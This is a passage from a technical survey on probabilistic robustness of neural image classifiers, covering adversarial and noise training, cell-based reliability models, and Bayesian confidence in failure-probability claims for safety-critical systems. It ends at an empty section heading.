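In weak noise, the PGD-trained network has the better published score, but it misclassifies 16.5% of all noisy images, compared with 6.7% for the network trained on uniform noise. The uniform-noise network is still more accurate at a noise size of 0.08 but less accurate at 0.1. Training on Gaussian noise works better in strong noise. At 0.12, the Gaussian-trained network classifies about 79.6% of all images correctly, practically the same as the PGD-trained network, and it is 9.5 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images.

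Zhang and colleagues leave out images that the network mislabels without noise, arguing that a network which resists noise while giving the wrong label is not robust in any useful sense. They also say that Robey and colleagues' code includes these images by mistake. But Robey and colleagues' formula compares each answer with the true label, so a network that keeps giving the wrong label already scores zero on that image. Leaving these images out is reasonable when measuring stability, but a failure probability has to include them, because a car that misreads a sign is in danger whether or not noise caused the error.

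The CVaR row also shows that a weak attack can overstate robustness. That network had 33.45% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but 0.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. PGD had missed adversarial examples, as happens with gradient masking.

*PRBench* also measures generalisation error, the difference between results on training images and on new ones. With noise of size 0.03, the difference was 11.4 percentage points for PGD training, 6.2 for ordinary training and 3.9 for CVaR. These must be differences over all images, since a test score of 99.63% allows a difference of at most 0.37 points. Some other kinds of adversarial training had much smaller differences than PGD, including one of only 5.3 points. One pass through the training images took 3 seconds for ordinary or noise training, 30 for PGD, 61 for CVaR and 160 for AT-PR.

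### Probabilistic adversarial training

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir tried to improve probabilistic robustness with a modified form of adversarial training. Their attack starts from an image of pure noise and takes 100 steps. Each step adds a little more noise and then moves towards images that are both close to the original and misclassified. The network trains on the resulting images, with less weight on those with the highest loss.

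They justify the method with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. The bound looks complicated, but their appendix reduces it to the average loss under random noise. A network that chooses a wrong label gives the true one a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. It follows that

$$1 - \text{PR}(x) \;\leq\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{\ln 2}.$$

An average loss of 0.069 therefore limits the failure probability to 10%. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 this way would require an average loss below 0.00007.

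The gains were largest in strong noise. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the larger of the two networks was 67.1% accurate at a noise scale of 0.2, compared with 59.0% after PGD training and 66.5% for MART, the best of the other methods. At a scale of 0.1, the advantage over PGD training was only 0.2 points, and accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 24.0% to 17.3%. On CIFAR-10, the smaller network gained 3.6 points over PGD training in the strongest noise but lost 13.3 points under attack. One training run on CIFAR-10 takes almost 12 hours on one graphics processor.

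Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir attribute part of the gain to giving extreme images less weight. On CIFAR-100, removing the weights lowered the larger network's score from 67.1% to 64.0% but barely changed the smaller one's. The weights are almost equal, though. With the published setting, an image with a loss of 10 gets 99% of the weight of an image with no loss. It is hard to see how such a small adjustment could add three points, and the tables don't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs.

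### Is probabilistic robustness a measure of safety?

Zhao links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety, arguing that safety requires keeping risk below an acceptable level and seldom requires that no adversarial examples exist. Zhao adds that safety is a property of whole systems, so an engineer still has to work out how a network's errors affect the rest of the system.

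Robey and colleagues trained a network that withstood at least 99% of random disturbances on 88.55% of the test images, but an attack reduced its accuracy to 0.71%. High probabilistic robustness is therefore not evidence of security. Webb and colleagues had already conceded that their measure may be unsuitable where there is an effective adversary.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Zhao co-wrote, proposes extending the measure to unsophisticated attackers who try random noise. For these attackers, the number of attempts matters as much as the probability that each one succeeds. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

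Zhao's other claim, that probabilistic robustness measures safety, holds only if the assumed disturbances resemble the real ones. In *PRBench*, the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 61.65% with uniform noise of size 0.1, 44.2% with Gaussian noise of the same nominal size and 43.24% with Laplace noise, which has more frequent extreme values. Improving robustness at one noise level can also reduce it at another. In an experiment by Webb and colleagues, a digit classifier trained against changes of up to 0.1 began to lose robustness to changes of up to 0.3 after about 20 passes through the data.

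Worst-case proofs do not have this weakness, because they hold for every distribution inside the ball. They can therefore be useful safety evidence too.

Wang and colleagues propose a compromise for engineers who do not know the distribution. They choose a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible distributions and take the lowest result:

$$\text{NPPR}(x) = \inf_{\omega \in \mathcal{P}} P_{\delta \sim \omega}\big(f(x + \delta) = y\big).$$

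If $\mathcal{P}$ contains the real distribution, this measure can't overstate the robustness. But if $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution in the ball, one of them puts all its probability on a single adversarial example, and the measure equals worst-case robustness. The result therefore depends on which distributions the engineer includes in $\mathcal{P}$.

CVaR can bound the failure probability when the real noise differs from the assumed noise. Suppose the failure probability is $p$ under the assumed noise, and the real noise makes no disturbance more than $k$ times as likely as assumed. The real failure probability is then at most $kp$, which is also the CVaR of the error over the worst $1/k$ of disturbances. If $p$ is one in a million and $k = 10$, the real failure probability is at most one in 100,000. This bound covers moderate mistakes about the noise, but if the engineer assumed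 independent pixel noise and the car met fog or a change in the light, $k$ would be far too large for the bound to be useful.

Wang and colleagues estimate their measure by training a generator of random disturbances to make the classifier fail as often as possible. The search can miss the worst distribution in the set, just as an attack can miss the worst image in a ball, and the true minimum may then be lower than the estimate. The procedure also doesn't use measurements of camera noise, so the engineer has to obtain those separately to show that the set contains the disturbances the car will encounter.

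## How can robustness evidence become a failure probability for a component?

A robustness estimate covers only the surroundings of one input, but a component's probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends on every input it may receive. To calculate the pfd, an engineer can divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often inputs fall in each cell and how often the network fails there, multiply the two estimates for each cell, and add up the results. The formula is correct by definition, but the cell frequencies and true labels are hard to find, and the published examples handle both in ways that can make a network look more reliable than it is.

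### The cell model

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, set out this method, and Dong and colleagues extended it to images and robots. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that the classifier mislabels the next input, which equals the pfd if every wrong label counts as a failure. With the inputs divided into $m$ cells that do not overlap,

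$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\, \lambda_i,$$

where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the classifier mislabels a random input from that cell. The earlier calculation for Stop signs in daylight, rain and snow had this form, with three large cells. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that everything in a cell has the same true label. The engineer estimates the gap between classes from the data and chooses cells smaller than the gap.
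2. Estimate each cell's weight $\mathrm{Op}_i$ by *kernel density estimation*, which places a small smooth hill over every recorded input and adds up the hills. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's volume, gives its weight. Repeating this on resampled data shows how uncertain the weight is.
3. Estimate each $\lambda_i$ by drawing random points from the cell and counting the wrong labels, or by multilevel splitting where failures are rare.
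4. Add up the products and combine their uncertainties.

If the two estimates for a cell are independent, the variance of their product is

$$\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i \lambda_i] = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\, \mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\, \mathbb{V}[\lambda_i] + \mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i]\, \mathbb{V}[\lambda_i].$$

Suppose the classifier mislabels 90 of 900 random points in one cell, so $\lambda_i$ is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Suppose also that the cell's weight is 0.00002 with a standard deviation of 0.000004. The cell then adds 0.000002 to $\lambda$, with a standard deviation of about 0.00000045. The variance of $\lambda$ is the sum of the variances of the cells' contributions, and the upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 1.96 standard deviations above the estimate of $\lambda$.

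Mu and Lim (2024), in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, warn that approximate estimates can miss adversarial examples and overstate robustness, and they use an exact binomial test instead. If a sample of 1,000 contains no failures, the approximation in step 3 gives a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty, while an exact calculation allows for a rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence. The difference matters most when a few cells have much of the total weight.

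### A square with 62,500 cells

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network must classify points in a square. Each point is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and the two classes could stand for red and green traffic lights. The team estimated the separation between the classes at 0.004013 and chose cells with sides of 0.004, giving a 250 by 250 grid. Each cell took 0.04 seconds, so the whole square took about 42 minutes. They also applied the method to two artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense. The unweighted cell error in the table is the mean of $\lambda_i$ over all cells.

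| Dataset | Test error | Unweighted cell error | Estimate of $\lambda$ | Upper bound (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

In the Siemens data, the classes meet near the middle of the square. Most mistakes and most inputs fall there, so the weights raise the estimate from 0.002982 to 0.004891. The points in the sparse dataset are spread more evenly, so the weights make little difference.

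Both papers contain an error in this table. They give 0.000004 as the variance of the Siemens estimate, but the printed upper bound of 0.004899 follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. A variance of 0.000004 would give a standard deviation of 0.002 and an upper bound of 0.0088. The figures for the other two datasets have the same problem.

### The true label of an unseen input

The test errors are harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data come from the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error and the cell model both estimate the same $\lambda$. But the Siemens test error is 3.7 times the cell model's estimate and far above its upper bound. The test error is almost ten times the estimate for the sparse dataset and 1.5 times for the dense one. Zhao and colleagues take the low cell error as a sign that the classifier is robust.

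A more likely cause is the way each cell gets its true label. A cell that contains a recorded point takes that point's label. If a cell contains points with different labels, the classifier is assumed to always fail there, which is cautious. Many cells contain no recorded points. For these, the classifier labels a random sample from the cell, and the majority label is treated as the true one.

A classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell therefore gets a failure rate of zero for that cell. Only empty cells with mixed answers add to $\lambda$. If the square is divided into a grid of equally weighted empty cells and the classifier's boundary runs straight down it, at most one column has mixed answers, and the minority answer fills at most half of that column. The estimate can't exceed 0.002 with 250 columns or 0.0005 with 1,000, however many of the classifier's answers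 are wrong.

In the Siemens example, the recorded points are the training data, on which the classifier's error was only 0.0005. Most of its mistakes on new points are probably in empty cells, where this method can't detect them. That would explain why the gap between the two estimates is smallest for the dense dataset, where fewer cells should be empty.

To justify the vote, Dong and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. This is enough for two labels but not for ten. With ten, a network could be right 30% of the time in some cell, three times as often as by guessing, and still give one particular wrong label 60% of the time. The vote would then treat that wrong label as the true one. Dong and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong if the network performs very badly in some regions, such as, perhaps, Stop signs under snow. They suggest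 paying people to label samples from such regions, which requires finding the regions first.

Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*, where an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. *DeepSample* (2024) belongs to a rival approach that estimates accuracy in operation by choosing test inputs carefully, so that people need to label only a few. This approach uses neither cells nor robustness evidence. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that labels from people can also be wrong, and that a small distance between two inputs doesn't by itself establish that they call for the same answer.

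The problem is easier for a component that controls movement, because a collision is a physical event and nobody has to supply a label. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao et al., 2024) applies the weighted sum to an underwater robot that learned by trial and error to steer into a docking cage. Each cell is a small range of starting positions. A program calculates a strip that contains every path the robot could take from that range, and the cell counts as safe if the strip never touches the cage.

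This approach requires a complete model of how the robot and the water behave, and the strip widens as errors accumulate. With the original software, almost every starting position looked unsafe. The team's improved version gave narrower strips and cut the average computing time from 129 seconds to 7. Across 500 starting positions, it was still more pessimistic than random simulation, as expected, because it allows for every possible path.

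### From a square to photographs

An image space has too many cells to examine them all. Dividing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image into only ten intervals gives $10^{3072}$ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore made two changes.

They first train a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and can approximately rebuild the image from them. Eight numbers are enough for an MNIST digit and sixteen for a CIFAR-10 picture. They estimate the operational profile in this compressed space, where the recorded images are denser, and give each image a weight $w_i$ according to how common similar images are. They then rebuild the image and place a perturbation ball around it in the original pixel space.

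The second change is to test only a random sample of $k$ balls, using multilevel splitting to estimate the failure rate in each. The result is a weighted average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}.$$

The table gives their results for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The radius is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Training error | Test error | Ball radius | Estimate of $\lambda$ |
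|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0051 | 0.0235 | 0.3 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.0173 | 0.0212 | 0.3 | 0.000177 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0190 | 0.0854 | 0.1 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.0013 | 0.1628 | 0.1 | 0.0968 |

Adversarial training lowers the estimate on both datasets, but the figures are implausible as failure probabilities. The ordinary MNIST network mislabels 2.35% of unaltered test images, yet its estimated failure rate with heavy noise is fifty times lower. In the 2021 version, Zhao and colleagues tested the 170,000 most heavily weighted cells of the compressed space instead of a random sample of balls, and estimated 0.0365 for a network with the same training and test errors. When the procedure changed, the MNIST estimate fell by a factor of 77, while the CIFAR-10 estimate rose from 0.234 to 0.315.

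Part of the reason may be the weights. If the dataset is a sample from the operational profile, as the authors assume, common kinds of image already appear in it more often. Weighting each image by how common it is then counts this twice. Suppose 90% of a robot's images show daylight and 10% show dusk, that the two kinds fill equal volumes of the compressed space, and that the network fails on a tenth of the dusk images and on no others. The true failure probability is 1%. A dataset of 100 images contains about 90 daylight images with a weight of 0.9 each and ten dusk images with a weight of 0.1 each, so the formula gives

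$$\frac{10 \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{90 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.1} \approx 0.0012,$$

about an eighth of the true value. A plain average over the 100 images would have been right. Zhao's 2026 paper describes the usual remedy, which is to choose weights that correct for the difference between how often a case occurs in the tests and how often it occurs in use. Dong and colleagues report that the weights were very uneven for MNIST, where the weighted estimate came out far below the unweighted one, and flatter for CIFAR-10, where the two were closer.

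The use of training images may be another reason. The number of balls for MNIST, 70,000, equals the size of the whole collection, which includes the 60,000 images used to train the network. This would matter because a network can make far fewer errors on images it was trained on. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, for example, mislabels 0.13% of its training images and 16.28% of new ones. Its estimated failure rate in noise, 9.68%, is lower than its error rate on new images without noise.

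The size of the ball also affects the result more than the size of the cells did in the square. The cells covered every possible input, so their size affected only the accuracy of the calculation. The balls around photographs cover a minute part of the image space, and their radius sets the strength of the assumed noise. Dong and colleagues take the radius from the gap between classes, which is unrelated to the camera. In a 2025 guide, Zhao recommends deriving it from the system's specifications and from how testers decide what counts as correct. *DEM* (2024), a paper on certifying classifiers for aircraft, argues more generally against measuring robustness around single points in a vast input space, and for assessing large regions instead.

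### Two robots and a hospital tool

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to two robots that use YOLOv3, a version of the YOLO vision program, to find objects in camera images. The first is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. The autoencoder compressed each image from 196,608 numbers to eight, and the balls had a radius of 0.06. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability. It also lowered the detector's *mean average precision* on test images from 0.917 to 0.854. (This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of objects that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right.)

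The second robot is a real four-wheeled vehicle that looks for five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training cut its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The largest drop was for one-way signs, from 0.99 to 0.52 on test images. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of ordinary accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the component less reliable. They publish both robots' failure probabilities only as curves, so the size of the effect is hard to determine.

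The estimates for both robots count only wrong labels. The paper leaves the object's position, the timing of its detection and its tracking to future work. If the wheeled robot detects a Stop sign too late but labels it correctly, the method records no failure.

In a third case, they checked the method against plain random sampling on a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The method's estimates agreed with those from 100,000 random samples. The estimated failure rate rose with the radius of the disturbances. The agreement supports the sampling procedure, but it does not show that the assumed disturbances resemble real errors in patients' records.

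### Which assumptions fail first?

The assumption most likely to fail first is that the data represent real use. Dong and colleagues note that it may not hold, because developers usually collect similar numbers of images for every class. Suppose a network mislabels 10% of one-way signs and 1% of each of four other kinds. On a dataset with equal numbers of each kind, its error rate is 2.8%. On a route where 60% of the signs are one-way signs, the rate is 6.4%.

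One proposed remedy is to reweight the data using expert judgement, simulations or records from similar products. The profile needs no labels, so its data are cheaper to collect, and a running system can keep updating it and check for sudden changes. These measures help when the frequencies of known conditions are wrong, but they help less with conditions that nobody has recorded, because a density estimate gives almost no weight to regions far from any data. Later work has not removed this difficulty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) still treats each observation of a vehicle's classifier as a draw from a stable operational profile.

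The assumption that disturbances are uniform within a cell is nearly as doubtful for images. The paper argues that cells are so small that inputs in the same cell differ only by noise, and that an engineer with better evidence can substitute another distribution. But a radius of 0.3 lets each pixel change by about 76 steps out of 255, which is not a small change. For one MNIST digit, the paper estimates that random noise within this radius fools the ordinary network with a probability of $5.85 \times 10^{-19}$. An attack found an error just outside the radius, at 0.3151, and a verifier could not prove that the network was safe within it. The estimate holds only for noise that changes every pixel independently, so it does not cover a change in the lighting.

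The assumption that each cell has one true label rests on the estimated gap between classes. This estimate is the smallest distance found so far, so new data can reduce it but never increase it. The estimate was 0.0044 for the sparse artificial dataset and 0.0020 for the dense one. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that in real image collections the gap is usually three to seven times the radius that robustness researchers use. But their own radii are much closer to the limit, at 0.1 for CIFAR-10 against an estimated 0.106. They propose re-estimating the gap as labelled data arrive and redrawing the cells if it changes much.

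Assuming independence mainly affects the upper bound. In the Siemens example, the bound is only 0.16% above the estimate, because errors in 62,500 independent cells largely cancel. But the weights are not independent. Each hill in the density estimate has a width of 0.2, or fifty cells, so a single recorded point affects the weights of thousands of cells. If the errors in all the cells moved together, the standard deviation could be up to 250 times as large, and the upper bound would rise from 0.0049 to 0.0069. That is an extreme case, because the weights must add up to 1, so an excess in one place means a shortfall elsewhere. The authors accept that independence is hard to justify, but they assume it because it makes the mathematics tractable. They suggest that Bayesian methods could relax the assumption.

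The image version leaves out even more uncertainty, because it counts only the variation between the sampled balls and treats the weights and the failure rate within each ball as exact.

### Generalisability times robustness

Both versions of the method sum it up in an equation:

$$\text{reliability} = \text{generalisability} \times \text{robustness}.$$

Generalisability is how well the network handles a new input, and robustness is how well it handles slight variations of that input. The equation is presented as conceptual, but as a rule of thumb it explains the wheeled robot case, because a gain in robustness does not help if it comes with a larger loss of generalisability.

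The equation also works as arithmetic if robustness covers only the inputs that the network initially classifies correctly, as in *PRBench*. An accuracy of 90% and a robustness of 99% then give about 89.1%. In the cell model, however, robustness means agreement with the true label, averaged over all inputs, so it is already 89.1% in this example. Multiplying it by the 90% accuracy again would wrongly give 80.2%.

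Zhao warned in 2026 against counting a variation again as a separate risk if the operational profile and the sampling already capture it. For example, photographs from a moving car already contain the camera's noise, so the error rate on those photographs includes the noise's effect.

Zhao and colleagues also describe their method as enlarging the test set with variations of each image, but these variations are not independent tests. If a team takes 10,000 photographs and makes a million noisy copies of each, it has ten billion test cases but only 10,000 scenes.

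## How much confidence can a failure probability carry?

A claim that a classifier's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 10,000 needs a stated confidence level. About 30,000 independent demands without a failure justify 95% confidence. Strong prior evidence can reduce that number to about 8,300, but robustness proofs do not yet provide such evidence for image networks. The calculation is also not valid if the demands are correlated, conditions change, or somebody attacks the system.

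### What testing alone can show

If the pfd is $p$, a classifier passes $n$ independent demands without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.0001$, this probability drops to 5% at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956.$$

A classifier with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass 29,956 demands without a failure at most 5% of the time, which is what classical statisticians mean by 95% confidence. Reaching 99% confidence takes 46,050 demands without a failure. If the classifier fails once, 95% confidence takes about 47,400 demands.

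Showing that a system meets a failure limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many tests. For a function that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of demands. Showing that such a function meets the SIL 4 ceiling of $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

The classic account of this limit is by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Their main example was the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail less than once in $10^9$ hours. They thought the requirement reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. To see whether tests could confirm it, they took an observer with no prior knowledge and a system with a constant failure rate. If the system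 has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, it will run for another $t$ hours with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but a 0.1% chance of running another million. It would need a billion failure-free hours to have a 50% chance of completing another billion.

Prior knowledge helps, but then nearly all the confidence comes from it rather than from the test. In the simplest version of their formula, an observer who expects a median of $b$ hours before the first failure will expect a median of $b + t_0$ hours after a test lasting $t_0$ hours. To reach a median of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing, the observer must have started with a median of 999,000.

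Finding and fixing faults during testing has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold.

IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at SIL 4. Yet, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, another part of the standard acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

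Later writers often cited Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can afford to gather. Cheap computing now allows far more simulated tests than in 1993, so other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment records every failure.

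### Why a bigger dataset may not help

The figure of 29,956 doesn't depend on how many inputs are possible, but it does require a random sample from the operational profile. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image datasets are not random samples. Their creators choose the classes, decide how many pictures each should have, and fill the quotas from search engines or by taking photographs. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, and it doesn't guarantee that the error shrinks as the sample grows.

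In the earlier Stop-sign example, the rare snowy signs alone contributed 0.0001 to the pfd, which would use up the entire allowance. A billion pictures would not reveal this if none of them showed a sign in snow.

Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation, and they recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead. Their argument is stronger against datasets from the web than against tests in actual use. They accept that all the X-rays a hospital takes in a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital alone, if X-rays change little from year to year. If a fleet of cars recorded every Stop sign on its routes, the recordings could similarly serve as a random sample for those routes.

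### The worst prior that fits

*Bayesian inference* is the usual way to combine tests with earlier evidence. The assessor starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of the pfd, and updates it with the test results. Confidence then means the updated probability that the pfd is below the limit.

When tests produce few failures or none, the assessment depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor can seldom justify every detail of one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many failure-free demands would justify a 99% chance that the next 46 demands also succeed. A uniform prior, which treats every probability of failure on demand (pfd) from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gave 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of the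 pfd and assumed the worst case within each range, which raised the number to 46,861.

This second calculation is an example of *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020), the early attempt that Huang and colleagues cited in their survey, applied CBI to neural networks. In CBI, the assessor states only a partial belief, and the calculation uses the prior that gives the lowest confidence among all those consistent with that belief. The partial belief can be, for example, an upper limit on the expected pfd or a probability that the software is perfect. The most useful form here is "the pfd is at most $\epsilon$, with confidence $\theta$".

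Suppose the requirement is a pfd of at most $p$, where $p$ is larger than $\epsilon$, and the classifier passes $n$ independent demands. The worst prior follows from two observations:

- A share $\theta$ of the prior lies between 0 and $\epsilon$. The tests support it least if all of it sits at $\epsilon$, where the chance of passing is $(1-\epsilon)^n$.
- The remaining $1-\theta$ could lie anywhere above $\epsilon$. The worst place is just above $p$, where the classifier violates the requirement but still has a chance of almost $(1-p)^n$ of passing.

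Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{pfd} \leq p \mid n \text{ passes}) \;\geq\; \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Let $\theta = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, $p = 10^{-4}$ and $n = 10{,}000$. The first term is $0.9 \times 0.905 = 0.814$, the second is $0.1 \times 0.368 = 0.037$, and the confidence is at least $0.814/0.851$, or about 95.7%.

The tests multiply the odds by 2.46, whatever the value of $\theta$. Odds of 9 to 1 become 22 to 1, but even odds become only 2.46 to 1, a probability of 71%.

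| Prior confidence $\theta$ | After 10,000 passes | After 30,000 passes | Passes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95.7% | 99.3% | 8,300 |
| 0.7 | 85.2% | 97.2% | 23,300 |
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 93.7% | 32,700 |
| 0.1 | 21.5% | 62.3% | 57,100 |

A strong prior belief thus cuts the required testing by more than two thirds, while a weak one makes CBI require more testing than the classical method. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proved a more general version of the bound and found the same pattern for self-driving cars. They calculated how many miles without a fatality would give 95% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The classical method required 275 million miles. CBI required 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers,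 and 476 million if that confidence was 10%.

CBI can never support a limit below $\epsilon$, however long the tests last, because all the favourable belief might be concentrated exactly at $\epsilon$. A failure during testing also greatly reduces the guaranteed confidence. If the assessor has not ruled out a perfect classifier, the worst prior puts the whole share $\theta$ on a pfd of zero. One failure refutes that value, so the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. The assessor can avoid this by stating a lowest plausible pfd, but with a floor of $10^{-6}$ in the example above, one failure in 10,000 demands would still reduce the confidence from 95.7% to 19.5%.

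### Can a robustness proof supply the prior?

The example assumed $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $\theta = 0.9$. The 2020 framework of Zhao and colleagues shows how a robustness proof could provide such figures. They illustrate this with a network that has one input variable, so all possible inputs lie on a line. A verifier proves that the label stays constant in a short interval around each of many recorded points. If 1,000 separate intervals cover 99.999% of the line and inputs are spread evenly along it, the next input falls outside them with probability $10^{-5}$. Even if the network misclassifies every uncovered input, its pfd is at most $10^{-5}$.

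This conclusion holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, and $\theta$ is the assessor's confidence that it is. The framework lists two possible faults: a bug in the verifier, or an input inside an interval with a different true label from the recorded point. Two other possible faults are a wrong recorded label and unevenly spread inputs. If the assessor gives each of these four faults a probability of at most 2.5%, the probability of at least one fault is at most 10%, so $\theta$ is at least 0.9.

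No statistics support a figure such as 2.5%. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In 1993, they had pointed out that someone who finds an error in a proof learns nothing about the true failure rate, which could be very high or very low. CBI is consistent with this, because the remaining 10% of the belief can be placed anywhere above $\epsilon$.

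For images, $\epsilon$ is the harder part. A perturbation ball of 8 steps around a 32 by 32 thumbnail covers about one part in $10^{3618}$ of the space of possible images, so no dataset could cover a useful share of that space. Real photographs occupy only a small part of it, but a new photograph of a Stop sign usually still differs from every recorded one by far more than 8 steps.

An engineer could instead take $\epsilon$ from the certified accuracy on fresh images, which gives 0.0147 for the best figure in the earlier comparison, for handwritten digits. This is far above the required pfd, so CBI would give no confidence that the network meets it. With the same $\epsilon$, $\theta = 0.9$ and a laxer limit of 0.05, 21 failure-free demands would give 95% confidence, compared with 59 from testing alone. Proofs could more plausibly provide an $\epsilon$ near $10^{-5}$ for networks with very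 few inputs, such as the six-input collision predictor that Webb and colleagues tested.

### How much judgement does θ contain?

Where no proof is available, $\theta$ has to come from experience with similar products and from expert opinion. Such experience builds confidence slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has succeeded in all $n$ previous uses. If the assessor began with no opinion about the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so a $\theta$ of 0.9 would take eight successes out of eight. "Success" here means that each earlier product achieved a pfd of $10^{-5}$, which somebody would have had to establish first. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this calculation optimistic, because it treats the new product as similar to the old ones.

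Salako and Muhammad still list how best to obtain partial priors from evidence as an open question, and they acknowledge that these priors strongly influence the result when the required reliability is very high. The justification given in the 2020 framework is that every safety case depends on somebody's confidence in its claims, whether or not anyone writes it down. That is fair, but writing $\theta$ down does not make it accurate. An assessor who can only place $\theta$ between 0.7 and 0.9 should report 85% to 96% for the example, rather than 95.7%.

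### Correlated demands

All of these calculations assume that demands are independent. A car approaching a Stop sign may take dozens of nearly identical photographs, and if the classifier reads one correctly, it will probably read the rest correctly too. In 2020 Zhao and colleagues said they believed such dependence has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but called for further study.

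Later work showed that the effect can be large. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which every demand has the same outcome as the first. A system with a pfd just above 1 in 10,000 then has a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

A companion paper, Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), extends the CBI bound to allow for correlated outcomes. Suppose the assessor in the main example has a 1% prior belief that outcomes tend to repeat. The worst-case prior then gives a confidence of 95.0% after 10,000 failure-free demands and 98.1% after 50,000, but confidence falls to 38% after 500,000 and below 1% after a million.

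Confidence falls because the worst prior puts the good classifier's pfd at exactly $10^{-5}$. Such a classifier would have less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 demands, while a bad classifier with repeating outcomes would almost certainly pass them. A perfect record could also mean that the tests were too easy or that the test equipment missed failures. A few isolated failures would rule out perfect repetition, and confidence could then rise towards certainty with enough further successes.

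The decline also disappears if the system might be perfect, since a perfect system never fails, no matter how long it is tested. Salako and Zhao consider this possibility for simple nuclear protection software. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that it applies to neural networks, because failures in them are so easy to find with attacks.

### Changing conditions

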